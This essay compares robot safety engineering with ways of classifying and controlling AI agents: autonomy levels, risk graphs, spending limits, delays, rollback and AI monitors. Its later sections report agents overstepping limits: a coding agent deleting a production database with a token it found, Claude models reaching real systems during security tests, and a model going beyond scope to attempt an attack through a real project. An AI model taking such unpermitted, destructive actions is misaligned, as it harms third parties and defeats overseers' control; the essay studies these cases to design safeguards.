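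A single grade would be misleading. AlphaGo chooses every move without human help, and a Waymo car also makes its own choices, but a bad move in Go only loses a game, while a bad choice by the car can kill a pedestrian. Grading efficacy separately would distinguish the two, although efficacy measures the size of an agent's effects and not specifically the harm they do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want regulators to match oversight to the kind of agent. They argue that identical rules for every agent would restrict some needlessly and leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. But their profiles don't come with rules, and a regulator would still have to decide how to weigh a profile's four grades against each other.

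### Levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. Their five levels are named after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked, while the user plans the work | Starts or approves every action |
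| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Can edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves or rejects, and can set the conditions in advance |
| 5 | Observer | Makes all the decisions | Can read the activity log and switch the agent off |

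In one example, a user requests a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user chooses the sources and data, and the agent summarises what the user is reading. At level 4, the agent chooses the data and the report's format, and asks the user only for things like a password or final confirmation. At level 5, it simply delivers the report. The agent uses the same model, tools and computer at every level.

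This scale grades what developers allow an agent to do. Feng and colleagues propose using it to issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with a written argument, similar to a safety case, that the agent stays at or below that level. An outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, would test that claim. Giving the agent a new tool or working environment could invalidate the certificate.

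The proposed test starts by letting the agent work alone. If it doesn't reach a required success rate, a user helps a little more in each round until it does. For example, if the required rate is 80% and an agent succeeds in 60% of tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice, it would be graded level 3.

This doesn't quite fit their definition. An agent that never asks for help and gets 40% of its tasks wrong would fail the first round, so it could not be graded level 5, but its owner could still leave it running unsupervised all night. The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which depends heavily on capability. Among unsupervised agents, a poor one is probably more dangerous than a good one.

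*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which is meant for agents that companies build for their own use, uses these five levels to measure autonomy and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has its own five levels, AL0 to AL4, based on how people and AI divide four kinds of authority. The cloud provider AWS sorts its customers' systems into four scopes and matches security controls to each. Systems in the first scope can only read or advise, and a person has to start them.

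Similar names can have opposite meanings on these scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the levels by Feng and colleagues with an earlier scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In the earlier scale, the AI is the "consultant" and contributes only when a person calls on it, while in Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads the work.

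None of these schemes takes its levels from a robot safety standard. Feng and colleagues borrow part of their definition of autonomy from robotics, but their 44 references include no such standard. The nearest connection is through an older ten-level scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *TrustX* traces graded autonomy back to this scale. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later extended the scale to four types of function, which resemble the four that IEC uses for medical equipment.

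### Levels based on the agent's code

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade agents by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest of their five levels, the program only displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between two paths that a programmer has written. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and with what inputs. At the fourth, it decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

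"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that risks to people increase as users hand over more control. It opposes developing fully autonomous agents, defined as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", because they might override human control. It concludes that agents over which people keep some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

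They drew up a list of values, such as accuracy, safety and privacy, from a review of product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They then reasoned about how increasing autonomy affects each value. For accuracy, a model's mistake at a low level might lead it to choose the wrong tool, while in an agent that takes many steps, one mistake can cause others. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

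Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion seems to contradict Chinzei's point about medical equipment that more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more risk. Some of the disagreement is over whether to count a good effect of autonomy as a benefit or as a reduction in risk. Mitchell and colleagues count the good that autonomy can do, such as guiding a blind person on a busy staircase, as a benefit to weigh against the risks. For a defibrillator, the IEC would count the mistakes that an untrained rescuer no longer makes as a reduction in risk. But Mitchell and colleagues are also concerned that people could lose the ability to intervene at all, a risk that a defibrillator doesn't pose.

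The top level is hard to apply to coding agents, which routinely write and run code. By the wording of the scale, they are fully autonomous even if a user approves every command. Feng and colleagues' scale would put an agent that needs such approval at level 1. The phrase about predefined constraints might exempt an agent confined to a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can't affect other systems. Feng and colleagues think careful development of level 5 agents may be justified in a sandbox.

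*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) also looks at code, but scores two attributes, the agent's impact and how the agent is overseen. The researchers inspect the orchestration code, which connects the model to its tools and determines when it runs, and they demonstrate the method on applications built with the AutoGen framework. An inspector can see, for example, whether the program waits for a person before it runs a command. Nobody has to run the agent, which saves money and avoids the risk that it does something harmful during the test.

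An agent's code shows what its developer has allowed. Feng and colleagues object that it doesn't capture how users and agents interact. Two people may use the same software very differently, with one reading every request for approval and the other having switched the requests off.

### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used the company's Claude models, including Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks for approval before each action. New users had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used Claude Code for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

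Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is encouraging, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

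Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The time an agent works without stopping is only a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

Anthropic also had Claude examine 998,481 uses of tools by its customers' agents. About 80% seemed to have some safeguard, and 73% some human involvement. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, though that is about 8,000 actions.

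Claude scored the same actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk but 2.9 for autonomy. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Like the crane and the lawn mower, these cases show that neither score can replace the other. The scores are rough, since Claude followed no fixed criteria and often couldn't tell a real action from a simulated one.

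Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It wants governments to focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in fewer approvals, but its data show that many users turn approvals off when they can. The study covers one company's models up to early 2026, and almost half of the tool use was in software engineering, where people can easily test the results. Its findings may not apply to agents that give medical or legal advice.

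### Government frameworks

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do. An agent that can search and read every file but change none has a small action-space and considerable autonomy. An agent that can browse the web and edit files, but needs approval at each step, has a large action-space and little autonomy.

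IMDA grades autonomy partly by human involvement, using four levels adapted from Feng and colleagues. At the lowest, a person reviews every action the agent takes, and at the highest, a person may only audit its actions afterwards. Autonomy also depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are.

IMDA defines risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, much as ISO combines probability and severity. It lists autonomy among the factors that affect likelihood, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable. The factors that affect impact include the agent's access to sensitive data and whether people can reverse its actions. Autonomy is only one of about ten factors, and IMDA doesn't combine them into a score.

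The framework includes examples of tiers from two companies. One, the pharmaceutical company MSD, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Lower-level agents go through a quick review, mid-level agents need an impact assessment, and higher-level agents go to specialists for review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD won't enable the highest levels until software can enforce its policies while the agents run.

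The software company Dayos works in the opposite direction, using the risk of a task to set the agent's autonomy. It scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For the 60% of requests in the lowest tier, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer. For the next 30%, it diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the solution. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Some of this seems optimistic. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset won't retrieve any files the impostor has copied.

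According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Putting an agent at a particular level creates no legal duty. MSD's and Dayos's tiers have consequences only because the companies impose them on themselves.

The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, covers industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity, but it does not sort agents into tiers. Its work on identity continues in a series of blog posts, the second of which is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The series also covers authorisation, which concerns what an agent is allowed to do, such as open a database, and not how much a person supervises the agent once it has access.

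The newest American guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA. ("Super intelligence" is its term for AI.) Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly intended for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. These agents form a single category, defined by both what they can do and how closely people watch them. The agencies also want organisations to score the severity of incidents in which agents break out of their limits without being instructed to, which grades what an agent has done rather than how autonomous it is.

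### Whether autonomy depends on capability

These schemes reflect a disagreement about whether developers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. Feng and colleagues say they can, because a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple agent has a lot if it runs calculations in the background all day. Their economic report example supports this, since one model could do the work at all five levels.

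Others treat autonomy as an ability. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, describes autonomous goal-pursuit as the ability to complete a complex task independently by learning from the environment. It cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which says an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. Removing an approval button doesn't give an agent this kind of autonomy. Morris and colleagues' levels are somewhere in between. *Defining AI Agents* says they correlate with how general a system is, although Anthropic reads the same work as treating autonomy as a separate choice about deployment.

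Much of this dispute is about the word "autonomy", which one side uses to mean independence from supervision and the other uses to mean the ability to manage without it. There is also a practical question of whether people will keep closely controlling agents as they become more capable.

In Anthropic's data, the longest turns grew steadily and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that capability wasn't the only cause. Users were also becoming more familiar with the product. But Anthropic's own staff apparently intervened less as Claude Code got better. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

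Suppose an employee checks 200 of an agent's actions a day and 1% are wrong. The employee should find two mistakes a day, which is enough to stay alert. If a better model gets only 0.1% wrong, there is one mistake in a five-day week, and the employee may well stop reading the other 999 requests. The agent would still be graded level 4 but would work almost as if it were at level 5. Feng and colleagues list such meaningless approvals as an open problem.

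A developer's choice is also more secure if it doesn't depend on the agent to carry it out. An agent told to ask before any "consequential" action must judge which actions are consequential, and it could get this wrong. If the payment service itself blocks payments until a person approves them, the agent's judgment doesn't matter, much as a delivery robot's speed limiter works whatever its planner decides. IMDA likewise recommends blocking access to a tool over telling the agent not to use it.

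Even these limits can weaken as agents improve. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit security flaws. An agent that can get around the payment service's check has more autonomy than its developer chose to give it. Feng and colleagues would require a new certificate when an agent's model or tools change, so in practice their scheme must also take capability into account. An agent could need a new grade after a model upgrade even if the rules for when it must ask for approval stay the same.

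## Applying the robot methods to an AI agent: a worked example

Suppose a company uses three AI agents:

- **Agent A** researches public web pages and drafts reports. Nobody watches it work.
- **Agent B** pays suppliers' invoices of up to €50,000. Nobody watches it work either.
- **Agent C** proposes databases to delete. An employee has to approve each deletion but is usually in a hurry.

On a scale based on autonomy alone, A and B are both in the top tier, and C ranks below them because a person approves its actions. Rules attached to these tiers would be as strict for drafting reports as for paying out €50,000, and more lenient for destroying the company's records.

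### Scoring the three agents

The risk graph for machinery uses severity, exposure and avoidance, and the same three choices can rank the agents. The definitions have to change, because these agents mostly endanger money and data, not people's bodies:

- **Severity:** S1 means that the company can repair the damage at any time or easily absorb it. S2 means that the damage is serious and permanent.
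- **Exposure:** F1 means that the agent takes potentially harmful actions a few times a day at most. F2 means that it takes them more often.
- **Avoidance:** P1 means that someone will probably notice a wrong action and stop or reverse it before the damage becomes permanent. P2 means that this is unlikely.

The graph leads to five results, which appear here as ranks from 1 (lowest risk) to 5.

| Agent | Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Rank |
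|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | S1: the company can correct or discard a bad draft | F2: hundreds of pages an hour | P1: somebody reads each report before using it | 2 |
| B | S2: the company can't get a settled payment back | F2: 20 payments an hour | P2: nobody checks the accounts until the end of the month | 5 |
| C | S2: the databases have no backup | F1: two deletions a day | P2: the employee approves within seconds | 4 |

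A falls to the bottom, and C rises to just below B. The ranks depend on the company's practices as well as the agent. If staff send A's drafts to customers without reading them, A rises to rank 3. If the company keeps backups that C can't reach, C falls to rank 2.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents in a similar order. It sorts their actions into twelve classes, mainly by whether anyone can reverse them. Going by actions alone, it rates a fully autonomous read-only agent as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The paper adds that access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier, so A's low rank holds only while it is limited to public pages. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) likewise puts an agent that makes irreversible payments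 with little review in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both use the same model.

C's rank also depends on how carefully the employee reads. Under the scheme by Hsu and colleagues, an agent counts as having human approval only if there is evidence in the logs that reviewers take their time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If they nearly always approve by reflex, the agent moves up a tier, whatever its settings are. The company can test this by planting wrong proposals and intercepting them before they take effect. If the employee approves 40 of 50 planted deletions, P2 is clearly right. If the employee catches 48, C should be rated P1 and falls to rank 3.

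A careful reviewer therefore lowers C by one rank and would do the same for B. Making the damage repairable lowers either agent by two ranks. Autonomy affects the rank mainly through avoidance, although it can also raise exposure, as it can for robots. But more autonomy cannot make a bad draft as severe as a €50,000 loss, so an autonomy tier needs a severity rating beside it.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) separates the two in this way, scoring the greatest possible harm from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. Averaging many scores is less helpful. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores twelve dimensions, and its example of a physical agent gets a 3 for each of autonomy, authority to act, reach of the damage and reversibility. The agent's average across all twelve is only 1.92, although the framework places it in the high-risk tier.

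### Making the payment agent safer

Robot designers change the machine itself before they add safeguards, and they rely on warnings last. The same order works for B.

The most thorough change is to remove B's permission to pay, so that it only prepares payments and a clerk releases them. This helps only if the clerk decides whether each payment should go out. A clerk who releases 20 payments an hour with one click each leaves the risk at rank 5. Nagaraj and Lee therefore want irreversible actions to go through a separate path with its own authorisation and no agent.

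They also give a mathematical argument for starting with prevention. Suppose a company can tolerate an average loss of $2,500 in the worst 1% of an agent's sessions, but 0.59% of all sessions end in an irreversible loss of at least $50,000. Those sessions make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least 0.59 × $50,000 = $29,500. Monitoring can't bring that average down to $2,500 if it can't stop the losses.

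The argument depends heavily on the assumption that monitoring can't stop the losses. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that prevention is partly replaceable if reviewers can block the action. With these illustrative figures, the reviewers would have to stop more than 91% of the losses. The hurried employee who approves C's deletions would stop far fewer.

If the company wants B to keep paying invoices, it can give B a separate bank account with €5,000 in it and no overdraft, which a clerk refills only after checking what B has paid. This is the closest thing to giving a robot arm a weak motor, since B can't pay out more than the account holds. The company can absorb a loss of €5,000, so severity falls to S1. A limit of €500 per payment wouldn't be enough, because 20 such payments an hour still add up to €10,000. The disadvantage of the separate account is that somebody else has to pay the large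 invoices.

The next safeguard could be a simple program without AI that compares the payee's account number with a list of approved suppliers, and the total with the purchase order, and blocks the payment unless both match. B must not be able to change the program, the list or the purchase orders. The program won't catch an invoice that B has already paid unless it also records invoice numbers, and it can't detect that a colleague approved an inflated order.

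Warnings come last. An email to the finance department after every payment changes little, because people soon stop reading such emails and the money has already gone.

| Measures in place | Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | S2 | F2 | P2 | 5 |
| Account limited to €5,000 | S1 | F2 | P2 | 3 |
| Limited account and independent check | S1 | F2 | P1 | 2 |
| Limited account, independent check and emails | S1 | F2 | P1 | 2 |
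| Independent check only | S2 | F2 | P1 | 4 |

Machinery designers instead use the graph to find out how reliable a safeguard must be. Their method requires a check of rank 5 reliability if B can spend €50,000 at a time, but only rank 3 if B has the small account.

### Restricted access

A fence keeps people out of a robot's reach. Limiting an agent's passwords, keys and permissions similarly keeps valuable things out of its reach. This principle, called least privilege, comes first in the guidance on agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

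In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a customer's live database on the cloud platform Railway. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says nobody had told the agent to delete anything. While working on an unrelated problem, it found an access token on the user's computer and concluded that deletion would help. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project, but this one gave access to the customer's whole account.

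OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) identifies the customer as PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform, and reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. According to Abdelwahab, however, Railway later recovered all the data. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and the agent's command had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

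A safeguard has to cover every route an agent could take to the same action. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted the database immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour wait to that interface too.

### Delay as a counterpart of distance

A robot's separation distance gives it time to stop before it reaches a person. For an agent, the company can instead add a delay before an action takes effect. The delay must be longer than the time people need to detect a mistake and cancel the action.

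Suppose the bank holds each of B's payments, and a clerk reviews the pending payments at 9 a.m. every working day. The worst case is a payment that B makes just after the review.

| Step | Monday to Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting until the clerk next looks | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Reading the list and noticing an odd payee | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Reaching the supplier to confirm | 4 hours | 4 hours |
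| Cancelling at the bank | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Margin | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Necessary delay | 32 hours | 80 hours |

A 48-hour delay would let a wrong payment from Friday morning go out on Sunday. The company could hold payments for 80 hours, which hardly matters for invoices due in 30 days. Or it could shorten the wait for the clerk, just as a faster scanner shortens the distance a robot needs. If a program immediately reports every payment to a new account, and someone is always on duty to check the report within an hour, a delay of nine hours is enough.

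If the delay is adequate and the clerk is careful, B's avoidance rating improves to P1, which lowers the original B to rank 4. Severity stays at S2 because the money can't be recovered once the delay ends. Counting the delay toward both avoidance and severity would credit B twice for the same measure.

The right length for the delay depends on how quickly someone will notice a mistake. Railway's 48 hours should be enough for a live database if it goes offline as soon as the agent deletes it, because customers will complain within minutes. But 48 hours is far too short for an archive that the accountants open once a quarter. No delay will help if the clerk can't tell a forged invoice from a real one.

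The company also has to decide what happens if nobody responds before the delay ends. At the second of the five autonomy levels in *Recursive Governance*, actions go ahead after a timeout unless a person intervenes. Under that rule, if the clerk is ill that week, every wrong payment goes out. The alternative is to cancel any payment that nobody has confirmed, but this turns the delay back into an approval step, and the clerk is again tempted to click without reading.

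Some agents can't wait at all. An agent that blocks suspicious card payments has to act within milliseconds, so its designer needs other measures.

### Staged release

The company can also let an agent's work take effect in stages. Suppose B has 400 invoices to pay. It pays five, waits until the suppliers confirm the amounts are right, and then pays the rest. If B has mistaken Swedish kronor for euros on every invoice, the company makes five wrong payments instead of 400.

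Staging works well for mistakes that affect every invoice, but poorly for isolated ones. If only one of the 400 invoices is wrong, the chance that it is among the first five is 1.25%. The company can improve the odds by starting with the most unusual invoices.

Railway uses a related method for changes to a customer's systems. It collects the changes in a list that the user can inspect, and nothing takes effect until the user releases the whole set. This returns the decision to a person, so the method's value again depends on whether that person reads the list.

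### Rollback as a safe state

Standstill is the usual safe state for a machine, but it can be a bad one for an agent. To pay an invoice, B sends the money and then records the invoice as paid. If someone stops B between these two steps, the invoice still looks unpaid, and B may pay another €50,000 when it starts again.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) demonstrates a failure of this kind in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. The researchers made LangGraph crash while it was saving its progress. On one machine, the restarted agent repeated a finished step, including its effects on outside systems, but a crash at the same point on another machine caused no repetition.

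The company can decide in advance what a stop should do at each point:

- **B has not yet sent the payment:** cancel it and halt.
- **B has sent the payment but not recorded it:** record it, then halt.
- **C has deleted half of a database:** restore the deleted half, then halt.

The company has set these responses in advance, so stopping doesn't depend on the agent's judgment the way it does for a humanoid robot that has to plan its own way to a safe state. Giving each payment a unique number that the bank accepts only once also prevents duplicate payments after an unexpected crash.

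When someone stops an agent, its pending actions may continue and its completed changes remain, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out. If B has 30 payments waiting at the bank when it halts, they will still go out unless someone stops them there too. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings a system to a halt "in a safe state", but whether an agent is in a safe state depends on which parts people stopped and what they preserved.

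*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of publicly reported incidents with coding agents, found that the state left after a stop matters more than the stop button itself. In one case, a limited schedule kept running after it should have ended. In another, an error message appeared for a change that had succeeded, which could lead to the change being made twice. The study recommends showing people which actions the agent completed and which it cancelled.

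How far an agent can roll back depends on what it has done. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes:

- **Idempotent:** The action changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file.
- **Reversible:** Another action undoes it exactly, such as deleting a file that the agent has just created.
- **Compensable:** Nobody can undo it exactly, but something can make up for it, such as a correction sent after a wrong email.
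- **Irreversible:** Nothing makes up for it at a reasonable cost, such as a settled payment or the deletion of the only copy of some data.

A better model doesn't help with the last class, because it can't recover money that B has already paid. Zhai and colleagues recommend changing the tools instead, for example by adding a way to cancel or by moving irreversible steps to the end of a task. B should finish all its checks before it pays anything.

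Some experimental systems prepare for rollback. *POLAR* (2026) describes one, SagaLLM, that works out a compensating action for each step in advance and carries out these actions in reverse order if something fails. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest capability it looked for, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments was even rarer.

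*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests building rollback into the services that agents use. For example, two people's agents might agree to a trade that will be reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. The paper warns that users may watch their agents less closely if they expect to be able to undo everything. That would make avoidance worse for actions that can't be undone.

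### Proposals that borrow from safety engineering

Khlaaf (2023) argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that AI developers should adopt the operational design domain from automated driving. Nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable use, Khlaaf reasoned, so each intended use needs its own risk assessment. In the same way, aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. For B, the domain might be invoices in euros from approved suppliers.

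Three years later, Hsu and colleagues combine the domain with an agent's autonomy, its permitted actions and its controls to form a claim that testers can try to disprove. For example, testers could send B an invoice in dollars and check whether it stops. The claim no longer holds if the agent goes outside any of these limits. Their paper is a working draft, and they don't yet report results from using this method.

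Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits which properties an agent may combine. It aims to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes input from sources that nobody has vetted.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

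Agent A has the first and third properties, so it may work alone. B reads invoices from outside, has access to the company's money and sends payments, so it has all three properties and would need supervision. If C reads only the company's own records, it has just the second and third, so the rule would let it delete databases without the employee.

That seems reckless for an agent at rank 4, but Meta acknowledges that the rule covers attacks, not an agent's own mistakes. A company that used the rule as a general measure of risk would misjudge C.

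*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the hazard-finding method described above for person carriers, to an agent that manages a calendar. The analysis starts with the people affected and what each could lose. In the paper's example, which involves no tool malfunction and no attacker, the agent moves a meeting because of a clash and tells the user's colleagues that the reason is an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease.

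Doshi and colleagues then turn the results into rules that a program outside the agent enforces. The program always blocks some actions, requires others, allows some without asking, and asks the user about the rest. For B, it might block payments to unknown accounts, require a record after every payment, allow small payments that match an order, and ask about everything else. This limits questions to cases where something is at stake, so people are less likely to approve by reflex. The researchers checked a formal model of the rules and found no way to leak private data within the limits of their search. They had not yet built the system for real agents.

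Khlaaf considers failure mode and effects analysis unsuitable for AI because it focuses on component defects and misses failures that arise from the system as a whole. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) tries to fix this with a version that also covers failures in an agent's planning and actions, and human causes such as unclear rules for escalating a problem.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses the method differently, to sort problems after monitoring has found them. It rates severity on four levels taken from a US military standard, and people investigate only the top two. This saves a lot of work. In 220 test runs of an auditing system, 243 findings went to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking. But sorting can't help with mistakes that nobody detects, and the monitors couldn't distinguish documents with deliberately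 planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference.

### Why the failure rates do not carry over

The five ranks correspond to performance levels a to e, but copying the failure rates too would give rank 5 a limit that the company could not practically verify by testing. Rank 5 would allow B fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, which at 20 payments an hour is fewer than one dangerous mistake in 200 million payments. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would require 600 million payments in a row without such a mistake, which would take B more than 3,400 years.

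The figure would mean little even if the company could wait. Khlaaf points out that such rates assume random failures, while software fails systematically. If B misreads the layout of one supplier's invoices, it may misread every invoice from that supplier until someone changes the software or the layout. A fraudster who discovers the weakness can exploit it every day. An hourly rate also depends on B's speed, because an agent that pays ten times as many invoices per hour, with the same error rate per invoice, makes ten times as many mistakes per hour.

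Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours as an example of how other fields limit harm. They don't adopt such a target for agents, which they score from 0 to 1 on twelve measures. They leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would otherwise get a good average. In their tests of 15 models, reliability had improved only slightly despite large gains in capability.

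The ranks can still help the company decide which agent to deal with first and which measure to try, but the company has to test a measure to get evidence that it works. A clerk can test the limited account in a few minutes by trying to pay €5,001.

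## Where the comparison between robots and AI agents fails

A payment agent with a small bank account is safer for the same reason as a robot arm with a weak motor: nobody has to predict what the system will decide. The case for borrowing robot methods extends this to agents in general. Designers can make a robot acceptably safe without predicting its choices, and agents resemble robots in the ways that make this possible, so the same methods should work for agents. The argument relies on six premises:

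1. People can limit the worst outcome, whatever the system decides.
2. Somebody can specify what the system is for.
3. A simple, independent device can detect when harm is about to happen.
4. Failures are independent of one another.
5. The system does not work against its own safeguards.
6. The system behaves in tests as it does in use.

Robots don't fully satisfy all six conditions either. Two identical scanners can miss the same glass door, and no force sensor can detect that a tablet is the wrong one. The comparison fails only on the conditions that agents meet much less well than robots do.

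### A limit on the worst outcome

A light, weak and slow robot arm can do little harm by its own movement, whatever its planner decides. An AI agent, however, may be able to start copies of itself, hand work to other agents and reach systems its owner never considered. If an agent with a spending limit of €5,000 splits its work among 200 helpers, each with the same limit, the helpers can lose €1 million in total.

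The company can prevent this by limiting the total, forbidding new agents and restricting how many actions they take per hour. These limits are worth having, but ISO would not count most of them towards a lower class for a robot, because they are software, which can fail. The small bank account is one of the few exceptions, and only if the agent can't reach the company's other accounts.

Limits on agents also fail because people set them up wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had instructions saying that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe,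 so such cases seem rare, at least in its records. However, isolation from the internet was the safeguard meant to keep anything the models did in the tests harmless.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July 2026, when models in its security tests acted against real, uninvolved people. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, which is also how robot designers think about a fence. AISI reported that it paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. An organisation can limit an agent's reach in this way, but it has to get the settings right every time, whereas a light robot arm stays light without any settings.

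### A fixed task

ISO ties a robot's risk assessment to its intended use. The developer of a general-purpose agent can hardly specify a single intended use, since the same agent might book a flight and then rewrite a payroll program.

The company that deploys an AI agent can still specify a use for it. "Pay invoices in euros from approved suppliers" is about as definite as "weld these car doors". But a company that rents an AI model can't find out what the model might do in any way comparable to the physical checks available for a robot. A hospital that gives a household robot a new job can weigh it and measure its speed before reassessing the risk.

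An agent can also leave its task without anyone asking it to. In AISI's test, the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and that this affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it attempted an attack through a real software project. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

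The test conditions were unusual in that the task was a cyberattack, the model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against such attacks were off. An agent that pays invoices has far less reason to attack anybody. Still, the test shows that a company can describe a task precisely without confining the agent to it. Only the agent's permissions can confine it, so the second premise is no more secure than the first.

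### Harm that a simple device can detect

Suppose a pension provider uses an agent to answer customers' questions, and the agent advises a woman of 58 to withdraw all her savings at once. The advice is polite and clearly written, but following it would cost her €30,000 in tax. No sensor can detect this mistake the way a robot's scanner detects a person one metre away. A program that could detect it would need her income, her other savings and the tax rules, which is most of what the agent itself needs to give good advice.

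Fraud is similar. A program can check whether a supplier's account number is on a list, but not whether the supplier delivered the goods listed on a convincing invoice.

The provider can often replace an AI agent's judgment with a simpler check, much as a barcode scanner does for a robot that hands out medicine. For example, it could send every withdrawal above €10,000 to a human adviser. This works for large, countable actions, but it doesn't help a customer who uses money held at another bank to follow bad advice.

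For the rest, developers commonly use a second AI model as a monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor as reviewing the agent's actions, the agent's written reasoning or both. Such a monitor is far more complex than a speed limiter and much harder to test. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

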